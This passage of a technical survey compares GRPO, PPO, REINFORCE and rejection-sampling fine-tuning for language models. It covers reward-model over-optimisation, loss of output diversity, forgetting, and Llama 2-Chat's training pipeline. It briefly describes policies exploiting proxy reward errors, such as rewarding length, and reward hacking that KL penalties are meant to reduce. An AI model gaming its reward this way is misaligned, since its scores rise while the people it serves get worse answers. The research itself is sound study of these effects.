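The team then asked why GRPO beats REINFORCE, which also uses every reply. Their REINFORCE gave each correct reply a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, with no baseline. If all four replies to a problem are wrong, this update makes all four less likely without indicating what to write instead. GRPO skips such prompts because tied replies have no advantage over one another. When the team removed these prompts from REINFORCE, its training reward improved substantially. Neither removing prompts with only correct replies nor dividing by the standard deviation helped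 much. A version that removed both kinds of prompt scored 56.4% and 28.5%, level with GRPO.

Xiong's team concluded that GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding prompts for which every sampled reply is wrong. This plausibly explains GRPO's lead over REINFORCE, but it can't explain any lead over RAFT, which trains only on correct replies and so already skips those prompts.

One result also does not fit the explanation well. Another variant subtracted the mean reward within each prompt. This sets every reward in an all-wrong group to zero, so it should also have removed the effect of those prompts. But it did not raise the reward, and the policy drifted further from its starting point. The variants may have differed in effective step size, since dropping prompts leaves fewer replies to average over.

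### One draw from the base model

*Is it RL or Data?*, from October 2026, reported less favorable results for rejection sampling. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on puzzles that a program can generate and solve. One puzzle is to take the integers from 3 to 51 that are divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square, and find the lower of the two middle values, which is 652.

The study used three small sets of training prompts. The easy set had 100 problems that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The mixed set had 100 problems, split roughly equally among easy, medium and hard. The curated set kept the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model solved at least once but not every time, which are the ones GRPO can learn from.

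For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the base model generated a single batch of 192 replies per prompt, and training made several passes over all the distinct correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, generating eight new replies to each of eight prompts per step. Each method generated 19,200 replies on the easy and mixed sets, but rejection sampling generated 14,016 on the curated set. Each combination ran with three random seeds, and the table gives average accuracy on 300 new problems.

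| Training prompts | Rejection sampling | GRPO | GRPO's lead, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 | 4.8 to 12.1 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 | 4.8 to 13.7 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 6.7 to 15.1 |

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain rejection sampling's worse results, because its configuration was chosen from a search over 27 combinations of learning rate, number of passes and prompt set, while GRPO ran a single published recipe. On the mixed prompts, the chosen rejection-sampling configuration trained in 7 GPU-hours across its three seeds, compared with 27 for GRPO, but the eight other configurations in the search took another 22, bringing rejection sampling's total to 29.

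Rejection sampling barely changed accuracy on the main test, where the models always took the likeliest token. The base model scored 67.3% before any training, so GRPO's lead over rejection sampling nearly equals its improvement over the base model. When the models sampled their answers instead, rejection sampling raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a control run of GRPO that rewarded any properly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%, so much of the gain from rejection sampling may have come from practice in finishing and stating an answer. The same control scored only 63.7% on the main test, so formatting can't account for GRPO's result there.

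GRPO's models wrote longer solutions, which affected their scores because any reply that hit the limit of 4,352 tokens counted as wrong. After training on the mixed set, 8.7% of GRPO's test answers hit the limit, compared with 2.0% of rejection sampling's, so the rule works against GRPO. GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every cut-off rejection-sampling answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong. On a separate set of harder problems, GRPO's replies hit the limit between 20% and 55% of the time, depending on the run, and the study draws no conclusion from those results.

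Three rounds of rejection sampling on the curated prompts reached 70.1%, 3.2 points higher than a single round. This gain is weak evidence that extra rounds help, because the three-round version also trained on more replies for more steps, and re-running a finished model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

These results all come from one synthetic task and one small model. The study also tested GRPO rather than PPO, without a KL penalty and with only one step per batch, so clipping had no effect. In Xiong's table, PPO scored 3.8 points below GRPO on one model and 1.5 points below on the other, so GRPO's lead here doesn't establish a lead for PPO.

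### Why the two recent studies disagree

Xiong's team found a gap of less than a point between GRPO and RAFT++, the best form of rejection sampling they tested, while *Is it RL or Data?* found a gap of 8 to 11 points. The two studies tested different kinds of rejection sampling. RAFT++ resampled at every iteration and had hundreds of thousands of problems. The later study used at most 100 problems and mostly trained repeatedly on a single set of samples from the base model. Its repeated version resampled three times, compared with 300 for GRPO. It never tested rejection sampling with new samples at every step, so, as its author says, it doesn't contradict Xiong's result.

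Resampling is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the studies have not isolated its effect. They also differ in the number of prompts, the models, the use of LoRA and how they scored answers. With 100 prompts, training for several passes over the same replies makes memorisation more likely, so a larger problem set might have closed some of the gap without any resampling.

### What wrong answers add when samples are fresh

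Two further studies held the freshness of the samples constant. *NFT* (2025) ran rejection sampling online, then added wrong answers through a supervised loss. Suppose a model solves a problem a quarter of the time. Its replies to that problem are one part correct answers to three parts wrong ones, so a model of the correct answers implies a model of the wrong ones, and training can fit both. The loss on a wrong answer is

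−log[(1 − rR)/(1 − r)]

where r is the share of correct replies and R is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. At the start R is 1 and the loss is zero. With r = 0.25, halving the answer's probability brings the loss down to −0.15, so training pushes wrong answers away. With suitable prompt weights, the first step on a fresh batch is identical to GRPO's.

Adding wrong answers to training raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 51.7% on a 7-billion-parameter model and from 52.8% to 59.2% on a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model started at 29.6%, so training on correct answers alone produced nearly 80% of its total gain. On the smaller model, plain GRPO scored 49.5%, only 1.2 points above online rejection sampling.

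Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went further and trained on wrong answers alone. For each batch of 1,024 problems, they sampled eight new replies per problem. One run trained only on the correct replies, raising their probability, and another trained only on the wrong replies, lowering theirs. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test.

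| Training | Correct with one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct replies only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong replies only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |

With one attempt per problem, training on correct replies alone scored within 2.5 points of PPO, and it beat PPO on two smaller competition tests. However, it lost more of the problems that the original model could solve occasionally. On a different model, Qwen3-4B, training on correct replies brought no improvement, while GRPO and training on wrong replies both reached about 94% on MATH.

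In theory, the two halves of the signal should not differ this much, because both point in the same direction on average for a single step on fresh samples. But Zhu and colleagues took several steps per batch, so the later steps used slightly stale samples.

Chance can also reduce the variety of correct solutions a model produces. Once the model always solves a problem, there are no wrong replies left to train on, but training on correct replies continues and makes whichever solutions happened to be in the batch more likely. Over many updates, one solution can crowd out the others. Training on wrong replies doesn't fully prevent this. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* that, in a simplified model of reasoning, RAFT, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all squeeze out rare correct solutions when there is no KL penalty.

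The value of wrong answers also depends on the checker catching them. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), two methods that rely on wrong answers had the best average chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts. The main method came first in nine of ten tests and lost the other to GRPO, on a benchmark where the checker caught the smallest share of wrong answers. A chat reward model scores answers without classifying them as right or wrong, so it is uncertain how much of this benefit would carry over to chat.

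The table sets the estimates side by side. Each row compares two methods, and the last column lists what else changed between them.

| Comparison | Gain, in points | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresher samples, correct replies only** | | |
| *Is it RL or Data?*, three rounds against one | 3.2 | More steps and more training replies |
| *ReFT*, online against offline | Under 2 either way | Cap on replies per question, settings |
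| **Wrong answers added, samples fresh in both** | | |
| *ReFT*, PPO against online self-training | 0.4 to 5.9 | Critic, KL penalty |
| *NFT* against online rejection sampling | 3.4 and 6.4 | Possibly prompt weights |
| Xiong and colleagues, GRPO against RAFT++ | 0.2 and 0.8 | Scaling of rewards within each prompt |
| Zhu and colleagues, PPO against correct replies only, MATH | 2.5 | Critic |

Training on wrong answers seems to help even when the samples are fresh, by anywhere from almost nothing to about 6 points. The evidence that fresh samples help is weaker than their reputation suggests. Both numerical estimates of their benefit are small, and the clearest support, from *DeepSeekMath*, concerns the later part of long runs.

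### Prompt weighting

Of the three influences, the weight given to each prompt is the hardest to isolate. In theory, rejection sampling can favour hard prompts, but only if it averages within each prompt. *Is it RL or Data?* instead pooled all correct replies. Hard problems made up 34 of its 100 mixed prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training replies (7%). GRPO drew eight replies each time it used a prompt, regardless of difficulty.

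The results follow the same pattern. On hard test problems, the base model scored 29%, the rejection-sampling models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%. On easy problems, all of them scored at least 92%. Capping the number of correct replies per problem, as Singh and colleagues did, might have narrowed the gap on hard problems without extra sampling.

Rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set. The study's author had predicted that curation would recover most of GRPO's lead, on the theory that reinforcement learning is largely a compute-heavy way of finding informative problems. Curation made no clear difference to GRPO, which in effect already ignores prompts on which all eight replies tie. The share of such prompts in the mixed set rose from under 30% early in training to over 60% at the end.

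Curation only decides which prompts are in the set, and the easy prompts in it still supplied most of the correct replies. *NFT* varied the weights directly and found that giving hard questions more weight improved its results, so part of its lead over rejection sampling may come from weighting rather than from training on wrong answers.

In *Is it RL or Data?*, rejection sampling still trailed GRPO by 7.7 points after three rounds of resampling. That gap combines the effects of GRPO's training on wrong answers, its different prompt weighting, a hundred times as many sample refreshes, a higher learning rate and a larger sampling budget. Separating these effects would require a rejection-sampling run that resamples at every step and weights prompts as GRPO does, which none of these studies includes.

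## Experiments on over-optimisation, diversity and forgetting

A model that scores higher after training may still be worse to use. Its replies may get high scores from the reward model but not from people, or they may all sound alike, and the model may have lost abilities. Researchers have tested PPO and GRPO for these side effects far more often than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Several studies use best-of-N sampling in its place, although that involves no training.

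### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

Researchers need to know the true quality of replies throughout a run to find the point at which a rising reward stops bringing better ones. Collecting human ratings at every point would be very expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to label pairs of replies, trained a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, and optimised against the proxy alone. They then used the gold model's scores to measure how much of the gain was real.

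The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as preferred. They then optimised against the proxies either by running PPO for longer or by drawing more replies in best-of-N sampling. Their main PPO runs had no KL penalty.

With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

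best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)

PPO: d(α − β log d)

In each formula, β controls how strongly over-optimisation lowers the score, and it shrank as the proxy grew. The constants differ between the two methods. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for PPO. The table illustrates both curves with invented constants, using α = 0.8 for best-of-N, α = 0.5 for PPO and β = 0.2 for both.

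| KL (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 10 | −12 | 0.39 |

In this example best-of-N peaks at a KL of 4 nats and PPO at about 20. This does not show that PPO is safer, because the same KL does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Best-of-N sampling only chooses among replies that the starting model already writes, so its KL grows roughly with log N. Each PPO step changes the policy left by the previous step, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change may have nothing to do with reward. For example, a policy that switched from "do not" to "don't" would add to its KL without making its answers better or worse.

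Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare different methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger proxy gain to match best-of-N's gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

Gao's best-of-N experiments did not fine-tune a model on the selected responses, so their results may not apply to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A model that perfectly imitated best-of-16 sampling would have a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 nats from the original model, but a model trained for many passes over a small set of selected responses can drift further.

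### Why the true score falls

Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall in true quality. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average. More optimisation would then keep raising average true quality, but half as fast as the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in the training examples, a proxy may learn to reward length and continue to do so after extra length stops helping.

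A KL penalty did not help with over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' runs. For a given amount of drift, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, so the penalty worked like early stopping. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' finding that a penalty was essential for stable training, since a penalty can still keep a run from drifting without limit. Gao's team used mostly default PPO settings and warned that the result might be sensitive to them.

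Over-optimisation also appears without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits the relation between KL and GPT-4 win rates for DPO and similar methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

More preference data delays the fall in gold score, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling could reach. This peak rose linearly with √(log M), which increases only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the data grow 500-fold. The trend also held when noise flipped about a third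 of the labels. In their theoretical model, a developer should let KL grow at the same rate as log M, because drifting further brings no gain and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues also tested an idealised version of KL-penalised reinforcement learning by reweighting 8,192 sampled replies by their proxy scores. The peak grew in the same way. They trained no policy in either test, so the results leave out the errors that a real PPO or fine-tuning run would add.

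### Over-optimisation with human judges

Dubois and colleagues tested whether real people also stop agreeing with the proxy reward. They ran PPO for more steps and sampled more replies per prompt for best-of-N sampling and for expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model on the selected replies. In all three cases, the win rate judged by people rose with the proxy reward at first, then fell as the proxy reward kept rising. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can therefore over-optimise even in a single round, without a critic or a policy-gradient step.

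The team saw the same rise and fall with their noisy pool of simulated annotators, but not when the single GPT-4 prompt was both labeller and judge. They suspect that inconsistent labels partly cause the fall. In further tests, the fall was strongest with both the varied annotators and the random flips, and it also seemed to occur with the flips alone.

Label noise can't be the whole explanation, because Gao's gold model labelled every pair consistently and its score still fell. A proxy reward model can also fail under heavy optimisation if it is too small or has seen too few kinds of reply. The GPT-4 experiment may have stopped before optimisation went that far.

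Consistent labels produced a better model. When people judged the outputs against Davinci003's, PPO won 50% of comparisons when trained on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels and 43% when trained on the noisy simulated pool's, about the same as the SFT model's 44%. PPO trained on the crowdworkers' labels won 55%.

### What a new reward model changes

Developers often collect new comparisons from the latest policy and retrain the reward model before optimising again. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the benefit. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the constants stay the same, and the distances add up. The total gold score is then

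k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra rounds add βd log k to the score. With the invented PPO constants and d = 10, four rounds would raise the score from 0.4 to 3.2. The gain is large because optimisation against each new reward model starts again on the steep early part of the curve.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for four rounds, using proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added labels for 1,000 instructions. The KL penalty was very weak, which let the policy drift far enough for failures to appear.

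After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. Part of this benefit came from having newer comparisons rather than more of them, because the score also improved when each reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions. Pooling the labels from every round worked best. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

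Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round could fail to recover from over-optimisation. After they over-optimised again in the second round, their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with a newly trained reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of randomness in the policy, which left it with too few alternatives to learn from. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights helped on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover.

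These were small models, and the study did not include rejection sampling. A retrained reward model should help rejection sampling select replies, as it helps PPO, because it has been trained on the current model's replies. But restarting from the base model may protect rejection sampling less than it protects PPO, because the previous model writes the candidate replies. If that model has learned a bad habit, the restarted model can learn it from those replies, unless the retrained reward model scores them too low to be selected.

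### Variety and unfamiliar prompts

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 sampling on LLaMA 7B. They tested how well each method generalised to prompts unlike the training prompts and how varied its replies were. For summarisation, they trained the models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles as well. For instruction following, they tested Dubois's released models on two unfamiliar sets of instructions, one of which required several steps per instruction. GPT-4 compared each reply with a reference answer.

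Both best-of-16 sampling and PPO beat the SFT model on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on summaries, and PPO on instructions. Moving from Reddit posts to news lowered all three win rates by similar amounts. But PPO generalised better on the multi-step instructions, where its win rate fell much less than the SFT model's.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, measured differences in meaning with a sentence-comparison model, and used another model to count contradictions. PPO's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's on the first two measures, but there was no meaningful difference on the third.

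PPO's summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike, which suggests that the policy was settling into a common style. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model, but its summaries of different posts were at least as varied as the SFT model's. The reward model's preferences alone therefore don't explain PPO's loss of diversity, and its training must have contributed.

Raising the KL penalty lowered both the win rate and the variety of summaries for each post, although in theory a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The diversity results cover only summaries. Early tests on instructions showed no meaningful differences, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

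Kirk's team did not fine-tune a model on the best-of-16 replies, so their experiment can't show whether rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps more variety than PPO. More recent work suggests that the answer would depend heavily on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. The table shows how the variety in meaning among replies to one prompt changed, averaged over 15 tasks and measured in percentage points of the base model's level.

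| Training path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety on both of the longer paths. The Think model learned from the replies of only two teacher models, while the Instruct model's data came from more sources. Instruct also started from the Think model's SFT version and regained some of the variety that version had lost. Training a small model on a larger model's selected replies could reduce variety as it did for the Think model, since all the examples come from one source.

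Reinforcement learning reduced variety only a little on average in these models, but it used a variant of GRPO with checkable rewards and no KL penalty, whereas the PPO runs in Kirk's study used a learned reward model. The effect also varied by task. On grade-school mathematics, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety in the Instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues point out that some lost variety is welcome, because a better model gives fewer different wrong answers.

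Loss of diversity can slow further training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted how many training questions a model had solved at least once. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved more questions at first, but eventually solved fewer than the base model did with the same number of samples. Its answers had become less varied even on questions it had never solved, so its success on some questions made it less likely to solve others.

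Too many passes of supervised training can have a similar effect. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a model trained until its loss was almost zero solved 15.8% of problems on a mathematics test with one attempt, while a moderately trained version solved 15.2%. With several attempts, the heavily trained model solved 27.0% and the other 30.5%. This matters for rejection sampling because it often makes repeated passes over one winning reply per prompt. A test that allows one attempt per problem could miss the decline, but the next round would have a poorer set of candidates to choose from.

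### Forgetting and drift on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied how much of its earlier abilities a model loses when it learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, with either GRPO or SFT on answers the model had not generated itself. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Before and after training, they tested the model on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming.

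They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at the same level of success on the new task. GRPO's scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as it improved on the new task, while SFT's fell, most sharply for the models trained on mathematics. They found the same contrast in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can.

They then looked for a measurement that would predict the loss. To run many tests cheaply, they trained a small network to recognise pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, then trained it further to say whether a digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even picture, so many different solutions were equally accurate. What best predicted how much the network forgot about clothes was

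KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task's inputs

where π₀ is the starting model. This averages over the starting model's outputs, whereas the usual PPO penalty averages over the trained policy's. A curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for different measures of how far the network's weights had moved. Results for SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The relation was weaker in the language models, where it accounted for 71%.

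Further tests support the view that forgetting depends more on the solution a model reaches than on the algorithm used to train it. The team worked out which correct labels for the digits would require the least drift, and a network trained on them with SFT forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. A network trained with SFT on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned network forgot about as little as that network had.

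KL can be used to compare forgetting across methods, but not over-optimisation. This may be because any large change to a model's outputs can disturb old abilities, whatever its direction, while over-optimisation depends on whether the change exploits an error in the reward model.

### Fresh replies or wrong answers

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could reduce forgetting. It trains on the model's own current replies, and it learns from wrong ones. To test these differences separately, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the science questions with four methods. One of these, SimPO, is similar to DPO and trains on pairs of good and bad replies, which in this experiment came from outside the model.

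| Method | Source of replies | Uses wrong replies | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Lower |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Current model | No | Lower |
| SFT | Outside the model | No | Higher |
| SimPO | Outside the model | Yes | Higher |

The 1–0 REINFORCE method gives correct replies a weight of one and wrong replies a weight of zero. It is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with new replies at every step, and it behaved much like GRPO. Wrong replies made little difference, which contradicts a study from the same year by Lai and colleagues, who credited wrong replies with reducing forgetting.

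There is a mathematical reason why training a model on a selection of its own replies causes little drift. Shenfeld's team proves that keeping only the correct replies gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original, measured by the KL from the new distribution to the old one. In the earlier example, where the model finds a problem's three solutions with probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, this distance is log 10, or 2.3 nats. Matching human demonstrations that always used the third solution would require a move of log 100, or 4.6 nats.

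*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that selecting replies once protects against forgetting less well than continual resampling. SFT on replies drawn only from the starting model caused severe forgetting. When the researchers drew new replies at the start of each pass through the data, the model roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. Reinforcement learning, which resampled at every step, was still the most resistant to forgetting.

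The likely explanation is that a finite set of replies is a poor substitute for the whole filtered distribution. The proof assumes that the model learns every correct solution in its original proportion, but a model that trains too long on one 200-token reply learns to repeat it. If the starting model gave the reply's tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.7, a model that always repeats the reply has a KL divergence of about 71 nats from the starting model. Fresh replies make memorisation harder because the wording keeps changing.

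Rejection-sampling fine-tuning should therefore cause little forgetting when the model resamples often and takes few steps on each batch, and more when it makes many passes over a fixed set. The risk of forgetting should be greatest when the replies come from another model, because the model being trained might rarely have written them itself. *Llama 2* describes a method between these extremes, which samples once per round, and one version of Llama 2-Chat lost some of its ability to rhyme.

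The prediction for PPO in chat training is less certain. The forgetting studies used GRPO or similar updates on tasks with checkable answers, which a model can often learn with little drift. A PPO run against a learned reward model can move the policy hundreds of nats from its starting point, as Wolf's did, and InstructGPT's scores on public benchmarks fell despite its KL penalty. Training on fresh samples steers a policy towards nearby solutions, but if the reward keeps rising as the policy moves away, it may not settle on one.

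## What developers report from full training pipelines

Companies that train chat models can use both PPO and rejection sampling, and several have. They train a model in many stages over weeks or months, gathering new preferences as it improves. Their technical reports cover much larger models than the controlled studies do, and describe practical problems that rarely arise in a short experiment. The reports are less useful for comparing methods, because a developer who wants to release a good model has little reason to pay for the extra runs that would show which stage helped.

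### Llama 2-Chat's five versions

*Llama 2* is still the fullest public account of both methods in one pipeline, covering chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Meta began with SFT on 27,540 human-written examples. When the team compared 180 of them with the SFT model's own replies, the replies were often about as good. Meta therefore moved annotation effort from writing demonstrations to comparing replies. The finding also made rejection sampling a reasonable next step, because if an ordinary reply already matched a human demonstration, the best of many could well beat it.

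Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, read replies from two variants of the model, picked the better one and rated how much better it was. Meta used the new comparisons to improve its reward models, then used those reward models to train the next version of Llama 2-Chat, which generated some of the replies for later comparisons.

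| Version | Where the selected replies came from | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT model | Rejection sampling |
| 2 | Version 1 | Rejection sampling |
| 3 | Version 2 | Rejection sampling |
| 4 | Version 3, plus top replies from earlier versions | Rejection sampling |
| 5 | Version 4, plus top replies from earlier versions | Rejection sampling, then PPO |

Each version seems to have involved only one round of sampling. In a comment on *LLM Training*, an article in Sebastian Raschka's newsletter Ahead of AI, a reader who had corresponded with the Llama 2 team wrote that the team generated all the replies before ranking them and fine-tuning. On that account, Meta's contrast between breadth and depth was very large in practice, because rejection sampling drew on about five models during the whole project, while PPO drew on 200 to 400 successive policies within version 5 alone.

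Meta fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2-Chat models on the highest-scoring replies from the 70-billion-parameter model. It also gives PPO settings for every model size, so the smaller models first learned to imitate a larger model and then, in version 5, trained on their own replies. Meta did not study how much the imitation contributed to the results.

### How well the reward models could rank

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a single model has trouble learning both when they conflict. On Meta's own test data, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time. This average hides a wide range:

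| Annotators' rating of the preferred reply | Helpfulness model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

When a model writes many replies to one prompt, the top few are likely to be close in quality. The reward model did little better than chance on close pairs, but it was much more reliable at telling a good reply from a bad one. Rejection sampling with this reward model therefore probably worked more by keeping poor replies out of the training set than by finding the single best one. Consistent with this, the team observed that the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared over successive versions.

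Meta also used the annotators' ratings to change the reward model's loss to

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

where the margin m is larger when the annotator saw a larger difference. With m = 1, a one-point lead for the chosen reply gives a loss of 0.69, where the ordinary formula gives 0.31. Training therefore keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta found that the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on clearly different replies, which helps PPO and rejection sampling alike.

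Meta also used the safety reward model to decide when context distillation had helped. In context distillation, the developer adds an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to a prompt, collects the reply, and trains the model to give that reply without the instruction. Meta found that this greatly improved bad replies to hostile prompts but could make good ones vague and preachy. It therefore kept the new reply only when the safety reward model scored it above the original, which is best-of-two selection between replies written with and without the instruction.

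### The third version's trouble with rhyme

Version 3 struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems. The team noticed this by reading the model's output, while its overall scores were still improving.

Meta did not establish the cause, but the training procedure is an obvious candidate. Each new version started from the base model and learned from earlier rounds only through the previous version's selected replies. If those replies contained few good rhymes, because few prompts asked for poems or because the reward model gave little weight to rhyme, the next version had few examples to learn from. Small losses would then compound. If each version rhymed 90% as often as the model that wrote its training replies, version 3 would rhyme 73% as often as the SFT model.

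Meta's team writes that from version 4 onwards it added top replies from all earlier versions, and that this brought considerable improvement and fixed the problem, but it gives no figures. A drawback is that the older replies come from weaker models and are further from what the current model would write. In this case, restoring lost examples seems to have mattered more than sampling every example from the current model. The controlled experiments on forgetting suggest that fresh samples protect against it, but new samples were drawn far more often in those experiments than in Meta's training.

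Repeated training also raised the best sampling temperature. In a further test, the team drew 25 replies to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured how much wording the replies shared. After RLHF, a higher temperature still made poems and stories more varied, but answers to factual questions stayed nearly the same.

Raising the temperature restores variety among the candidates for some prompts but not for others. The lack of variety is harmless when the model repeats a correct fact, but when the model repeats a wrong one, the reward model has no better candidate to select.

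### What PPO required for version 5

For version 5, Meta ran PPO on the model produced by rejection sampling. Each iteration used 512 new replies, split into eight groups of 64, with one gradient step per group. PPO trained on each reply only once, but clipping could still take effect because the policy had changed seven times between generating the replies and training on the eighth group. The clipping range was the usual 0.8 to 1.2.

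PPO's reward took more preparation than rejection sampling needs to select replies. PPO used the safety score if the prompt carried a safety tag or the safety model scored the reply below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the replies below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe replies, so the safety tags on prompts were an important second safeguard.

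The program then transformed the scores in two steps that rejection sampling does not need. First, it stretched the scores, which lay between 0 and 1, by reversing the sigmoid function, so that 0.90 became 2.2 and 0.99 became 4.6. It then rescaled the results to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which the team found important for stability and for balancing reward against the KL penalty.

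The penalty was light on this scale. Meta set β to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. At 0.005, a reply with a log-ratio of 20 nats against the original policy lost a tenth of a standard deviation of reward. Meta says the penalty stabilises training and reduces reward hacking, but it reports no run without one.

Meta trained for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. On the 70-billion-parameter model, iterations averaged about 330 seconds.

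| | 200 iterations | 400 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Replies generated | 102,400 | 204,800 |
| Gradient steps | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Time for the 70-billion-parameter model | 18 hours | 37 hours |

A 37-hour run is short for a model of this size. Meta doesn't give the number of GPUs, but even with 1,000 of them, the run would add only about 2% to the 1.72 million GPU-hours it spent on pretraining. This estimate excludes the other runs a team needs to find good settings.

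The figure also depends on an engineering fix. Meta's training software split the model's weights across many processors, which worked well for gradient steps but slowed text generation about twentyfold. The team fixed this by assembling a full copy of the weights on each machine before generation and deleting it afterwards. If generation took half of the 330 seconds, an iteration without the fix would have taken nearly an hour, and a run of 400 iterations about 16 days. PPO's reputation for needing a lot of compute may partly come from systems that lacked such fixes.

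Meta doesn't state how many prompts or replies per prompt it used for selection, so nobody can do the same sum for rejection sampling.

### Whether PPO improved version 5

*Llama 2* charts progress against ChatGPT, with separate points for version 5 with and without PPO. Raschka points out in *Ahead of AI* that the version with PPO did better. However, the paper contains no matched comparison of PPO and rejection sampling. Meta did not report a version trained with PPO alone, which Raschka says he would like to see, or one that used PPO's budget for another round of rejection sampling.

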